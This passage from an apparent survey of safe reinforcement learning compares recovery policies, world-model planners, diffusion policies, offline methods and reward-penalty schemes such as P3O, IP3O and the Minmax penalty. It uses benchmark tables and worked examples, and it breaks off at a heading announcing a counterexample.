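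A weak recovery policy can be worse than none. On Walker2D, another simulated robot, weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO and prevented the robot from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend first testing a recovery policy on states from which the robot would otherwise fall.

### An unresolved comparison with Recovery RL

Daneshmand and colleagues used a modified version of Recovery RL in these tests. They kept its rule for recording data, which stores the action the main policy proposed instead of the one the recovery policy took. They replaced its learned safety critic with their own safe region and its off-policy training with PPO. This isolates the effect of the recording rule but provides little evidence about Recovery RL as a whole.

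They then tried three sizes of safe region to see whether this version could do better. On Go1, the smallest region gave the fewest falls during training, with 1,335 ± 761 (standard deviation across seeds) over three seeds and 1,566 ± 1,033 when they extended the test to ten. SafeExplorer had 830 ± 216 falls.

Recovery RL's average fall count is nearly twice as high, but its runs varied so much that chance could explain the difference. Daneshmand and colleagues report a p-value of 0.16, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six if the two methods were equally safe. They therefore call the comparison unresolved. Their published averages and standard deviations give a p-value closer to 0.05 in the same kind of test (Welch's t-test), so the evidence may be somewhat stronger than they suggest, though still weak. The comparison also favoured Recovery RL,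 because they used its lowest fall count from three settings.

The difference in return on Go1 is much clearer. SafeExplorer averaged 5,509, and its worst seed reached 5,214. All 59 runs of the two retuned competing methods (Recovery RL and a method that penalises the agent for needing recovery) scored lower than that worst seed.

Fall counts are an unreliable measure of safety even with ten seeds. Daneshmand and colleagues ran SafeExplorer on Ant in two batches of ten seeds with the same settings, and it averaged 866 falls in one batch and 423 in the other. A method with half as many falls as its rival in a single batch may therefore be no safer.

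## World models and diffusion policies

A cost critic summarises everything that may happen after an action in one number, whereas a world model predicts the next state, its reward and its cost, one step at a time. The agent can try out a whole plan by feeding each prediction back into the model with another action. A diffusion policy replaces the agent's actor with one that can represent more complicated choices of action.

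### Planning inside a learned model

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) builds a world model for Safety Gymnasium robots, including some that see only camera images. An encoder compresses each image into a short code, and a recurrent network predicts the next code from the current one, the action and a memory of earlier steps. Other networks predict the reward and cost from the code and reconstruct the image, which forces the code to retain the image's contents. A reward critic and a cost critic estimate the reward and cost that follow the last step of a plan.

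The agent plans afresh at every step, using the constrained cross-entropy method:

1. The program draws many action sequences from a normal distribution, adds some from an actor trained on reward alone, and runs them all through the world model.
2. It scales the predicted cost of each sequence up to a whole episode. Ignoring discounting, a 10-step sequence with a predicted cost of 0.5 corresponds to 50 over 1,000 steps, so it fails a limit of 25.
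3. If enough sequences pass, the program ranks those by predicted return. If too few pass, it ranks all of them by lowest cost.
4. It fits a new normal distribution to the best sequences and repeats the process. After a set number of rounds it draws one sequence, and the robot executes only the first action.

A second version also subtracts λ times the predicted long-term cost when it ranks the safe sequences. A third version, BSRP-Lag, does no planning while the robot acts. Its actor learns from imagined 15-step sequences, so this version is close to the ordinary Lagrangian method but uses imagined instead of real experience.

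After 2 million steps on five image-based tasks, with five runs each, BSRP-Lag had about the same return as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, but 94.3% lower costs. A version that plans at every step had higher returns on PointButton1, where obstacles move, but BSRP-Lag did better on PointPush1, where the best technique is to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box. The planner had difficulty finding that technique, perhaps because its action sequences were too few and too short.

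Accurate prediction isn't enough for safety. One baseline planned with the real simulator instead of a learned model and still struggled to stay safe on PointButton1. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its short plans and its lack of a cost critic to estimate the danger beyond the end of each plan.

### A cost limit that changes with the policy

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, found that a fixed cost limit for imagined plans works badly. If the agent counts only the cost within a plan's three steps, a limit of 1 allows about 70 violations in a 200-step episode. If it adds the cost critic's estimate of later costs, almost every plan exceeds the limit early in training, because the policy is still unsafe and the estimates are high. The agent then explores very little, and learning stalls until the estimates fall below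 the limit.

SPOWL compares plans with the current policy. It simulates several sequences in which the policy chooses the actions, and averages their predicted returns and costs. A new plan must have at least the average return and at most the average cost. The robot executes the plan's first action only if the critics also rate it no worse than the policy's action on both reward and cost. Otherwise, the robot takes the policy's action. The policy learns with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty to the usual weighted cost.

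Planning supplied more than 60% of the actions, but how much it helped depended on the task. On DoggoGoal1, where the robot has four legs to coordinate, the policy alone learned faster than planning alone. On PointPush1, combining the two did much better than using either alone.

The two papers report conflicting results on reconstruction. Huang and colleagues found that the reconstruction loss greatly affected how far SafeDreamer could reduce costs, whereas adding a decoder to SPOWL lowered returns without improving safety. This may be because SPOWL receives short lists of sensor readings, which need much less compression than images.

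### Sample efficiency and safety

Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with other methods after 5 million steps, giving all of them sensor readings rather than images. The table shows return / cost. TD-MPC2, the planning method on which SPOWL is based, ignores cost.

| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lag, limit 2 | PPO-Lag, limit 25 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 8.5 / 13.5 | 14.5 / 19.7 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
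| PointGoal2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 1.8 / 35.9 | 2.0 / 33.7 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 1.5 / 33.5 | 4.4 / 24.2 | 20.8 / 34.2 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 43.7 | 3.7 / 33.6 | 33.4 / 103.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 3.5 / 7.5 | 18.4 / 30.5 | 34.8 / 51.2 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 21.8 | 27.9 / 72.6 |
| AntGoal1 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 0.2 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 | 5.1 / 23.6 | 61.0 / 70.9 |

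SPOWL had a higher return than PPO-Lag on every task. PPO-Lag with a limit of 2 exceeded that limit on five tasks and learned almost nothing on the other two.

Five million steps is a short run for PPO-Lag, however. When Spoor and colleagues trained PPO-Lag with the gradient update for 35 million steps, it reached a return of 22.8 on PointGoal1 at a cost limit of 25, much closer to SPOWL's 26.9 than the 14.5 in the table. Most of the difference in return at that limit therefore seems to come from sample efficiency. But at a limit of 10, PPO-Lag's return was only 6.6 even after 35 million steps, while SPOWL kept its cost at 1.5 with almost the same return as TD-MPC2. On PointPush1, PPO-Lag reached only 4.4 in the longer run, compared with SPOWL's 18.7. The implementations differ, but SPOWL seems to find safe and effective behaviour that PPO-Lag does not, even with seven times the experience.

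Sample efficiency also reduces harm during training. On PointGoal1, SPOWL's average cost per training step was 0.0133, or about 66,500 in total over 5 million steps. PPO-Lag with a limit of 25 incurred about 180,500 over the same period. If PPO-Lag kept its cost at exactly 25 per episode for 35 million steps, its total would be 875,000, about thirteen times SPOWL's. For a robot that learns in the real world, the total cost during training may matter more than the final policy's cost. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL still violates constraints early in training.

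These results do not isolate the world model's contribution, because SPOWL also reuses old experience, which PPO-Lag does not, and aims for nearly zero cost. CVPO, which reuses experience but has no world model, matched SPOWL's return on PointButton1 with 10.1, at a cost of 53.6. But CVPO's cost limit was 25, so the table contains no agent that reuses experience and aims for nearly zero cost without a world model.

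SafeDreamer's zeros also need some caution. Huang and colleagues point out that a robot that stands still is safe, and returns of 0.1 on PointButton1 and 1.1 on DoggoGoal1 suggest that SafeDreamer's robots did little more than stand still. The AntGoal1 result is not evidence about the method, because the software needs episodes longer than 16 steps and the Ant's episodes can end sooner. Huang and colleagues reported that on PointGoal1, with images as input, SafeDreamer matched the return of an agent that ignores cost and committed almost no violations.

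### Policies that denoise a random action

An ordinary actor usually outputs a normal distribution, which has a single peak. If a robot can safely pass a pillar on either side, a normal distribution that covers both options may peak at steering straight into the pillar. A diffusion policy can give high probability to left and right and very little to the middle.

To choose an action, the program starts from random noise and removes the noise in several steps. A score network φ indicates the direction in which actions become more probable, and each step moves the action that way and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise:

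$$a^{\tau-1}=a^{\tau}+v_\tau\,\varphi(s,a^\tau,\tau)+\sqrt{v_\tau}\,\epsilon .$$

Here τ counts down to zero, v_τ sets the size of the step, and ε is standard normal noise. Different random starting points can end on different sides of the pillar.

Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, presented at ICML, studied how to train such a policy under a cost limit while the agent interacts with its environment. Their policy uses five denoising steps. The natural approach is to make actions with a low value of the Lagrangian more probable:

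$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{-L(s,a)/\beta},\qquad L=-Q_R+\lambda\,(Q_C-d),$$

where Q_R and Q_C are the critics' predictions, d limits the discounted cost, and a small β concentrates the policy on the best actions.

Training has been found to be unstable when a diffusion policy weights actions by exp(L/β), where L is predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost. Because L is in an exponent, a small change in λ can change the policy drastically. With β = 0.1, raising λ from 1 to 1.5 cuts the odds of choosing an action with one more unit of predicted cost than the alternative by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148. Oscillations in λ therefore cause large swings in behaviour. The score network also follows the slopes of both critics, which are irregular early in training, so denoising can lead to actions that are both rewarding and dangerous.

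Their fix, Augmented Lagrangian-Guided Diffusion (ALGD), replaces L with

$$L_A=-Q_R+\frac{1}{2\rho}\Big(\big[\lambda+\rho(Q_C-d)\big]_+^2-\lambda^2\Big).$$

The gradient of L_A with respect to the action is −∇Q_R + [λ + ρ(Q_C − d)]₊∇Q_C. The bracketed term gives each action its own multiplier, which responds immediately to a predicted violation, as in ALaM. The quadratic term also curves the objective upwards around the limit, so denoising leads more reliably back to safe actions.

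Cheng and colleagues state that the fix leaves the optimal policy's distribution unchanged, but their formula does not support this in general. Where the bracket is positive, L_A exceeds L by (ρ/2)(Q_C − d)², which is zero only for an action exactly at the limit. With ρ = β = 1, the fix makes an action whose Q_C is 2 above the limit e² ≈ 7 times less likely relative to one at the limit. A CMDP limits only the average cost, so the fix can discourage a mixture of low-cost and high-cost actions that the CMDP would allow.

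In the experiments, the diffusion policy reached the cost limit much faster with the augmented Lagrangian than with the plain one, and λ fell to zero. When λ = 0, L_A reduces to −Q_R + (ρ/2)[Q_C − d]₊², an ordinary quadratic penalty with a fixed weight, so the stable version of this elaborate method ended up with a very simple objective.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the simple objective would be enough without diffusion. They gave SAC the same augmented Lagrangian and found no consistent improvement. ALGD met the cost limit on all the Safety Gym and speed-limit tasks they tested, with competitive returns. On the PointButton tasks and HalfCheetah, some baselines earned high returns but went well over the limit. The off-policy baselines used the same ensemble of six cost critics as ALGD, so the ensemble does not explain the difference. This is fairly good evidence that the diffusion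 policy itself helps, although training took almost three times as long as with SAC. Results still depended on the weight ρ. Values between 0.5 and 2 worked best on PointButton1, and with much larger ones the agent explored too little.

### Learning from fixed datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from recorded experience without acting, so training itself does no harm. But the critic may wrongly predict that an action missing from the dataset is rewarding or safe, and the agent cannot test that prediction before deployment.

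DSRL, which Zuxin Liu and colleagues published in 2024, is the usual benchmark for safe offline learning. It provides datasets for tasks from Safety Gymnasium and a similar simulator, Bullet-Safety-Gym. Normalised return runs from about 0, the lowest return known for the task, to about 1, the highest. Normalised cost is the cost divided by the limit, so a value of 1 or less is safe.

Generative models suit offline learning because they can imitate a varied dataset, which keeps the agent close to actions in the data. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) treats control as sequence prediction, predicting the next action from a target return, a target cost and the recent history. One trained model can therefore serve several cost limits, but the actual cost is not guaranteed to match the target. FISOR, a diffusion method, aims for zero violations. It learns from the data which states still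 allow the agent to stay safe, and favours actions that keep the agent in those states. It does not use a cost limit, so it cannot use a looser limit to earn more reward.

Safe Diffusion Q-learning, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Policies*, presented at AAMAS, trains a diffusion policy to minimise

$$L_{\text{imitation}}-\eta\,Q_R+\lambda\,\max(0,\;Q_C-\kappa).$$

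The first term keeps the policy close to the data. The last term is the same penalty that the Unrolling Safety Layer uses, with a threshold κ. To be cautious, the method trains two critics for reward and two for cost, then uses the lower reward prediction and the higher cost prediction.

Kushwaha and colleagues prove that the policy's cost exceeds κ by at most a few error terms, some of which shrink in proportion to 1/λ. One of these is 2ηB/λ, where B is the largest possible discounted return. If rewards are at most 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and η = 1, then B = 100 and λ must be 200 to reduce this term to 1. The proof assumes that the cost critic's error is bounded for every state and action, which is hard to ensure with a fixed dataset.

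On 12 DSRL tasks, with three seeds each, the method stayed within the limit every time and had the highest return of any safe method on six. CDT stayed within the limit on only four tasks, but had the highest safe return on three of them. A much simpler baseline, which imitates the safe episodes in the dataset, was safe on ten tasks and had the highest safe return on two. Kushwaha and colleagues did not test their penalty with an ordinary actor, so it is unclear how much the diffusion policy contributed.

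### A multiplier chosen by a bandit

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published at NeurIPS, propose a wrapper called O3SRL that can turn any offline learner into a safe one. The wrapper replaces every reward in the dataset with

$$r'=r-\lambda\,\big(c-(1-\gamma)\kappa\big),$$

where κ is now the cost limit. The term (1 − γ)κ spreads the limit evenly over the steps. With κ = 5, γ = 0.99 and λ = 2, a harmless step gains 0.1 and a step with a cost of 1 loses 1.9. The learner then treats r′ as an ordinary reward, so it does not even need a cost critic.

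Setting λ is harder offline than online because the program cannot run the policy to measure its cost. Estimating the cost from old data is unreliable, and the errors can build up over many updates. O3SRL avoids this estimation by using a bandit algorithm to choose λ from a few values, five in the main experiments. The algorithm repeatedly picks one value, observes the result for that value alone, and adjusts its probability of picking each value. It favours values for which the learner's estimated total of r′ is low. These are the high values, which penalise cost more, when the policy is unsafe, and the low values when it is well within the limit.

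After each choice, the learner makes just ten gradient updates. The base learner is TD3+BC, which is TD3 with an added term that keeps actions close to those in the dataset.

Chemingui and colleagues prove that the average of all the policies from training approximately solves the constrained problem. Storing every policy would take too much memory, so they use only the last one, which the guarantee does not cover. In the earlier three-route example, the average policy met the cost limit of 4, although most of the individual policies had a cost of 5.

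### The wrapper compared with generative models

Chemingui and colleagues compared O3SRL with eight other methods on eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, using a strict cost limit of 5 and three seeds. The table gives normalised return and cost for O3SRL and the two generative methods.

| Task | O3SRL | CDT | FISOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.25 / 0.00 | 0.27 / 2.57 | 0.09 / 1.28 |
| CarRun | 0.96 / 0.02 | 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.74 / 0.00 |
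| DroneRun | 0.32 / 0.68 | 0.58 / 0.07 | 0.31 / 2.52 |
| AntRun | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.70 / 1.66 | 0.43 / 0.27 |
| BallCircle | 0.62 / 0.06 | 0.61 / 2.03 | 0.32 / 0.00 |
| CarCircle | 0.66 / 0.11 | 0.71 / 1.58 | 0.37 / 0.00 |
| DroneCircle | 0.49 / 0.23 | 0.55 / 1.14 | 0.48 / 0.17 |
| AntCircle | 0.48 / 0.00 | 0.45 / 6.59 | 0.24 / 0.04 |

At this limit, the wrapper's return was clearly higher than FISOR's on five of the eight tasks and about the same on the two drone tasks. FISOR had a higher return within the limit only on AntRun. CDT broke the limit on six tasks. On the other two, it did better than O3SRL, slightly on CarRun and by a wide margin on DroneRun, where its cost was also lower.

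O3SRL was the only method whose average cost stayed within the limit on all eight tasks, but a single run can exceed the limit even when the average of three does not. On DroneRun, its mean cost was 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs cannot be negative, two of the three runs must have had almost no cost and the third a cost of about twice the limit.

Adding a Lagrange multiplier to an offline learner is not enough by itself to produce a safe and effective policy. BEAR-Lag, which does this with a different learner, had costs between 7 and 30 times the limit on seven tasks and a return near zero on the eighth. The choice of base learner mattered less for O3SRL. With IQL, another offline method, as the base learner, returns on the four Circle tasks fell by 0.03 to 0.08 and the policies stayed safe.

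Chemingui and colleagues also trained O3SRL on four of the tasks at limits of 20 and 40. It stayed within both limits on average, and its returns were higher than at the limit of 5. On BallCircle, its return rose from 0.62 at a limit of 5 to 0.69 at 20 and 0.76 at 40. They did not report CDT or FISOR at the two looser limits, so the comparison with generative models holds only for a limit of 5. A looser limit might favour CDT, which came close to the limit of 5 on several tasks.

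The comparison did not include Safe Diffusion Q-learning, and its scores are not directly comparable because Kushwaha and colleagues report costs as multiples of a limit that they do not state. Their limit was probably looser than that of Chemingui and colleagues. On the six tasks the two papers share, imitating safe episodes was safe on five in Kushwaha and colleagues' results but on only one in Chemingui and colleagues' results.

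## Penalties written into the reward or the loss

O3SRL writes the cost into the reward and leaves the rest of the learner unchanged, but it still runs a bandit to choose the weight. The simplest risk-regularised methods fix the weight in advance. Some subtract a set amount of reward for every unsafe step, as in the penalty baselines that Yun and colleagues compared with PS2-RL, while others penalise only cost above the limit. Others end the episode, so the agent loses any reward it could still have earned. These methods need at most one cost critic, and several need none, so most of the difficulty is in choosing the size of the penalty.

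### Why a finite penalty can be enough

An exact penalty charges the agent only for cost above the limit:

$$F(\pi)=J_R(\pi)-\kappa\,\max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

In the three-route example, routes A, B and C have returns of 10, 8 and 6 and mean costs of 5, 5 and 0, and the limit is set at 2. If the agent has to settle on one route, A scores 10 − 3κ, B scores 8 − 3κ and C scores 6. A is best when κ is below 4/3, and C is best when it is above. Only C is within the limit, so any κ above 4/3 gives the right answer, whether it is 2 or 2,000.

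An agent that can choose at random can do better than C. If it takes A in a fraction q of episodes and C in the rest, its return is 6 + 4q and its mean cost is 5q. The limit allows q up to 0.4, which gives a return of 7.6. Raising q further adds 4 to the return and 5κ to the penalty per unit of q, so the score falls if κ is above 0.8. With κ = 1, for example, A scores 7, C scores 6 and the mixture with q = 0.4 scores 7.6.

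The ordinary Lagrangian objective penalises all cost, not just the excess over the limit, so no value of λ makes this mixture the unique optimum. Under the exact penalty, the mixture is the unique optimum.

The threshold of 0.8 is the optimal Lagrange multiplier λ*, and the same holds in general. Suppose that a policy exceeds the limit by x, and let J* be the best return within the limit. If there is no duality gap, no policy's Lagrangian at λ* is higher than J*, so

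$$J_R-\kappa x=(J_R-\lambda^*x)-(\kappa-\lambda^*)x\;\le\;J^*-(\kappa-\lambda^*)x .$$

If κ is larger than λ*, the right-hand side is below J*, so the agent never gains by breaking the limit. When the agent must choose a single route, there is a duality gap, which is why the threshold was higher in that case, at 4/3.

A quadratic penalty does not have this property, because its slope is zero at the limit. If the agent loses (ρ/2)x² for exceeding the limit by x, it will increase x until the marginal penalty ρx equals λ*. In the example with ρ = 1, the agent's mean cost settles at 2.8 instead of 2. Only an infinite ρ would remove the excess, so methods such as APPO and ALaM combine the quadratic term with a multiplier.

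### P3O

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exact penalty to PPO. Several of them later designed the Unrolling Safety Layer. Their method, P3O, minimises

$$-\mathbb E[w A_R]+\kappa\max\Big(0,\;\mathbb E[w A_C]+(1-\gamma)(J_C-d)\Big),$$

where w is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A_R and A_C are the reward and cost advantages, and J_C is the discounted cost of the old policy. The expression after the comma predicts how far the new policy will be from the limit. If the old policy's cost was 30, the limit is 25 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 0.05, and the penalty applies until the average weighted cost advantage has dropped to −0.05. P3O also applies PPO's clipping to both advantages.

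While the penalty applies, the actor's gradient is the same as in a Lagrangian method with λ = κ. When the predicted cost is within the limit, the gradient is the same as in plain PPO. P3O is therefore like a Lagrangian method whose multiplier jumps between 0 and κ and doesn't depend on past violations. This avoids the overshoot that comes from accumulating violations, but the update can change direction abruptly at the limit.

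Zhang and colleagues prove that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if κ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier, and Belouadah and colleagues repeat this condition. In fact, κ has to be strictly larger than that multiplier. In the example with κ = 0.8, route A scores 10 − 2.4 = 7.6, the same as the best permitted mixture, even though its cost of 5 is over the limit.

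A very large κ can also increase the error that comes from estimating the new policy's cost from states that the old policy visited. Zhang and colleagues show that this error is at worst proportional to κm√δ, where m is the number of constraints and δ measures how much the policy has changed. If κ doubles, δ must fall to a quarter of its value to keep this bound the same. They suggest either raising κ gradually up to a maximum or rescaling the advantages so that one fixed κ suits many tasks, and they report stable results over a wide range of κ.

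They ran five seeds on two main tasks. In AntCircle, a four-legged robot earns reward for moving in a wide circle but must stay within a smaller region. In PointGather, a robot collects apples and avoids bombs. The table gives average return / cost.

| Method | AntCircle, limit 50 | PointGather, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 / 46.2 | 4.57 / 0.51 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 / 34.5 | 3.14 / 0.51 |
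| CPO | 214.5 / 57.7 | 3.11 / 0.73 |
| PPO-Lag | 189.8 / 27.7 | 3.49 / 0.48 |

P3O's return was 34% higher than PPO-Lag's on AntCircle and 31% higher on PointGather. But on AntCircle, PPO-Lag's cost was only slightly over half the limit, so a better-tuned multiplier would probably have narrowed the difference. FOCOPS was also well within the limit there, and its 95% confidence interval for return overlaps with P3O's. The PointGather result is stronger, because three of the methods had almost the same cost and P3O's return was by far the highest.

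Each constraint added to P3O requires another penalty term and a critic for the new cost. In a navigation task with separate limits for hazards and pillars, agents trained with only one constraint satisfied it but violated the other. An agent trained with both satisfied both but earned a lower return.

### IP3O

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that P3O gives the agent no reason to reduce its cost until it reaches the limit. Their method, IP3O, replaces max(0, x) with a smooth function of the predicted violation x:

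$$\mathrm{CELU}(x)=\begin{cases}x & x\ge 0\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) & x<0 .\end{cases}$$

Below the limit the function is negative, so the agent earns a small bonus for a lower cost. The bonus cannot exceed α times the penalty factor η, so the agent has little incentive to keep lowering the cost. The function's slope is e^{x/α}, so the weight on cost below the limit is ηe^{x/α}. Hazra and colleagues set η = 20. With α = 0.5, the weight is 2.7 when the predicted cost is 1 below the limit and 0.05 when it is 3 below.

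Hazra and colleagues state that IP3O has the same solutions as the constrained problem if η is at least λ*, but the proof fails just below the limit. There it needs η·CELU(x) to be at least λ*x. Near zero CELU(x) is almost equal to x, and multiplying a negative x by the larger number η gives a lower value, not a higher one. In fact, the best policy under this objective stays below the limit by

$$\alpha\,\ln(\eta/\lambda^*) .$$

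For the three routes with a limit of 2, this margin is 0.5 × ln(20/0.8) = 1.6. The agent would therefore keep its mean cost at 0.39 and earn 6.3 instead of the 7.6 that the limit allows. With a limit of 25, a margin of that size would hardly matter. Hazra and colleagues acknowledge in a second theorem that the incentive can reduce the return.

In effect, IP3O is P3O with a safety margin and a smoother change at the limit. Hazra and colleagues compared it with nine other methods on speed-limit, navigation and Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, training for 2.5 million steps with a limit of 25. On the speed-limit tasks, IP3O stayed within the limit, while FOCOPS and the projection method PCPO had higher returns on Ant and HalfCheetah but exceeded it. P3O had lower returns than IP3O, which Hazra and colleagues attribute to the abrupt change in P3O's gradient. On the Bullet tasks, IP3O was generally the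 most compliant method, with some loss of return.

The results depended on α, which Hazra and colleagues set to 0.5, 0.1 and 1.0 for the three groups of tasks. At 0.1, the setting for navigation, the policy often exceeded the limit but earned more reward, as the formula for the margin would predict. If λ* is 2, the margin at α = 0.1 is only 0.23, far less than the average cost is likely to vary between batches of episodes. Hazra and colleagues did not compare IP3O with P3O trained at a slightly lower limit, so we don't know how much of IP3O's advantage comes from the margin and how much from the smoothness.

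### Charging for the cost so far

P3O and IP3O penalise the average cost of a batch of episodes, so they can miss a disastrous episode if the others are harmless. Penalising single episodes requires the agent to know how much cost it has already incurred. If the limit is 25, a robot that has incurred a cost of 24 should behave more cautiously than one in the same place that has incurred none. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, AAAI 2024) therefore adds the cost so far to the state and puts the penalty in the reward.

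The penalty might, for instance, be κ for each unit of cost beyond d. If an unsafe step takes the running total from 4 to 7 and the limit is 5, the agent loses 2κ. Over an episode with total cost C, these deductions add up to κ·max(0, C − d), and an ordinary algorithm then maximises

$$\mathbb E[\text{return}]-\kappa\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;C-d)\big].$$

Unlike P3O, this method takes the maximum for each episode before averaging. With a limit of 5, route A has a mean cost of exactly 5, so P3O would never penalise it. But one episode in twenty exceeds the limit by 95, so the average excess is 4.75. A now scores 10 − 4.75κ, while B, which never exceeds the limit, scores 8. B becomes the best choice once κ is above 0.42. This protection requires one extra input to the agent but no extra network.

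Jiang and colleagues adapt the idea to limits on expected cost, on the probability of a high cost and on CVaR. They argue that a large enough penalty always leads to a policy within the limit, because only episodes that break it incur a penalty. But if κ is very large, the agent will avoid almost any chance of exceeding d, which is much stricter than keeping the average cost at d.

### Ending the episode

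A designer can also end the episode as soon as the agent does something unsafe. The agent then loses all its future reward, so the designer does not need to add an explicit penalty. If a robot receives a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, it loses up to 100 in discounted reward when a long episode ends early. The size of the penalty adjusts automatically to the task, and it grows as the agent becomes more skilful and has more future reward to lose.

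Ending the episode at a violation deters the agent only if it expects positive total reward from continuing. A robot that loses 1 per step until it reaches its goal can avoid the remaining losses by crashing at once. Ending the episode also treats a slight violation like a serious one, and so many episodes may end in their first few steps that an unskilled agent learns little about the rest of the task.

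*Constraints as Terminations*, which Chane-Sane and colleagues published in 2024, softens the method for legged robots. A violation ends the future rewards only with some probability:

$$\delta=\max_i\; p_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\;\frac{[x_i]_+}{x_i^{\max}}\Big).$$

Here x_i is the violation of constraint i, such as the amount by which a joint's torque exceeds its limit, x_i^max is a reference value for a large violation, and p_i is the highest probability of termination for that constraint. The program multiplies the value of future rewards by 1 − δ, so the simulator does not have to restart the robot. If that value is 100, p_i is 0.25 and the violation is half the reference value, then δ = 0.125 and the agent loses 12.5.

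The method requires only small changes to PPO and no cost critic or multiplier. Chane-Sane and colleagues tested it on a real four-legged Solo robot crossing difficult obstacles and report that it followed its constraints very well. The designer still chooses the probabilities p_i, which have the same role as penalty weights, and the formula contains no limit on the average cost.

### The Minmax penalty

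Zhang and colleagues argue that learning reasonable policies by subtracting penalties directly from the reward is intractable, because each penalty size defines a different problem. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) argue instead that a single reward is enough if the agent works out the penalty size itself.

The two groups define safety differently. In *ROSARL*, each episode ends in either a safe goal or an unsafe state, and a policy is safe if it minimises the probability of an unsafe ending from every starting state. There is no cost limit, and return matters only among equally safe policies. The Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes the best policy safe in this sense.

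Nangue Tasse and colleagues explain the idea with a chain of four states. The agent starts at s0 and wants to reach the goal s3, which is reachable only through s2. State s1 is unsafe. Action a1 leads from s0 to s2 with probability 1 − p and to s1 with probability p, and action a2 swaps these probabilities. From s2, every action reaches the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise leaves the agent in s2. Each move has a reward of −1.

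If p = 0, a1 takes the agent to the goal in two moves, for a return of −2. If entering s1 also has a reward of −1, a2 ends the episode after one move with a return of −1, so the best policy is to enter the unsafe state immediately. a1 is the better choice only if the reward for entering s1 is below −2.

For the general case they propose the bound

$$\bar R_{\text{MIN}}=\min\Big\{R_{\text{MIN}},\;(R_{\text{MIN}}-R_{\text{MAX}})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\},$$

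where R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. The diameter D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, taking the worst starting state and the slowest policy that does eventually finish. The controllability C measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety:

$$C=\min_{\pi_1\ne\pi_2}\;\max_s\;\big|P_s^{\pi_1}(\text{safe})-P_s^{\pi_2}(\text{safe})\big| .$$

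Each pair of policies has a starting state from which their probabilities of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest of these maximum differences across all pairs.

The bound comes from comparing the largest extra reward an unsafe policy can collect with its smallest expected loss from the penalty. An unsafe policy cannot collect more than (R_MAX − R_MIN)D above a safe one before the episode ends, and from some state it is at least C more likely to incur the penalty. If the penalty times C exceeds the possible gain, the unsafe policy must be worse. When p = 0 in the chain, D = 2 and C = 1, so the bound is (−1 − 0) × 2/1 = −2, which is the threshold found above.

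Taken literally, the definition makes C zero whenever two different policies are equally safe. This happens in the chain, where the choice of action in s2 has no effect. Nangue Tasse and colleagues ignore such pairs in their calculation, and the argument in the previous paragraph still holds if C covers only pairs that differ in safety.

### The algorithm, line by line

An agent cannot easily measure D and C, because both depend on every possible policy. The algorithm estimates the penalty from the values that the critic has already learned. It starts with the lowest and highest rewards, R_MIN and R_MAX, and the lowest and highest values, V_MIN and V_MAX, all at zero, and repeats these steps:

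1. The agent chooses an action with its usual algorithm, such as TRPO, and observes the reward and the next state.
2. The program lowers R_MIN if the reward is the lowest so far, and raises R_MAX if it is the highest.
3. It sets V_MIN to the lowest of its old value, R_MIN and the critic's value for the current state.
4. It sets V_MAX to the highest of its old value, R_MAX and the same critic value.
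5. It sets the penalty reward to the lower of R_MIN and V_MIN − V_MAX.
6. If the next state is unsafe, it replaces the reward from the environment with the penalty reward.
7. The usual algorithm updates the policy and the critic.

If the critic's values have ranged from −3 to 12, an unsafe state gives a reward of −15. The rule follows from the bound, because R_MIN·D and R_MAX·D are roughly the worst and best returns an agent can get. The rule leaves out the division by C, and omitting it is correct only if the environment is deterministic. Nangue Tasse and colleagues reply that in a random environment each accident lowers the critic's values, so the penalty keeps growing.

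However, the penalty can never shrink. V_MIN and V_MAX keep the lowest and highest values seen so far, so a single wild estimate from an untrained critic stays in the penalty for the rest of the run. An excessive penalty still makes the best policy safe, but it can slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues showed this in a small grid world where the agent had to walk round lava and a random action replaced its chosen one a quarter of the time. When they fixed the reward for lava at different values between −5 and 0, the agent learned more slowly with the harsher rewards and learned unsafe policies with the milder ones. The learned penalty was a good compromise.

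### A counterexample to the theorem

Under the 2023 theorem, every optimal policy is safe if the reward for unsafe states is below the bound (part i). If that reward is above the bound, every optimal policy is unsafe, whatever the other rewards are (part ii).

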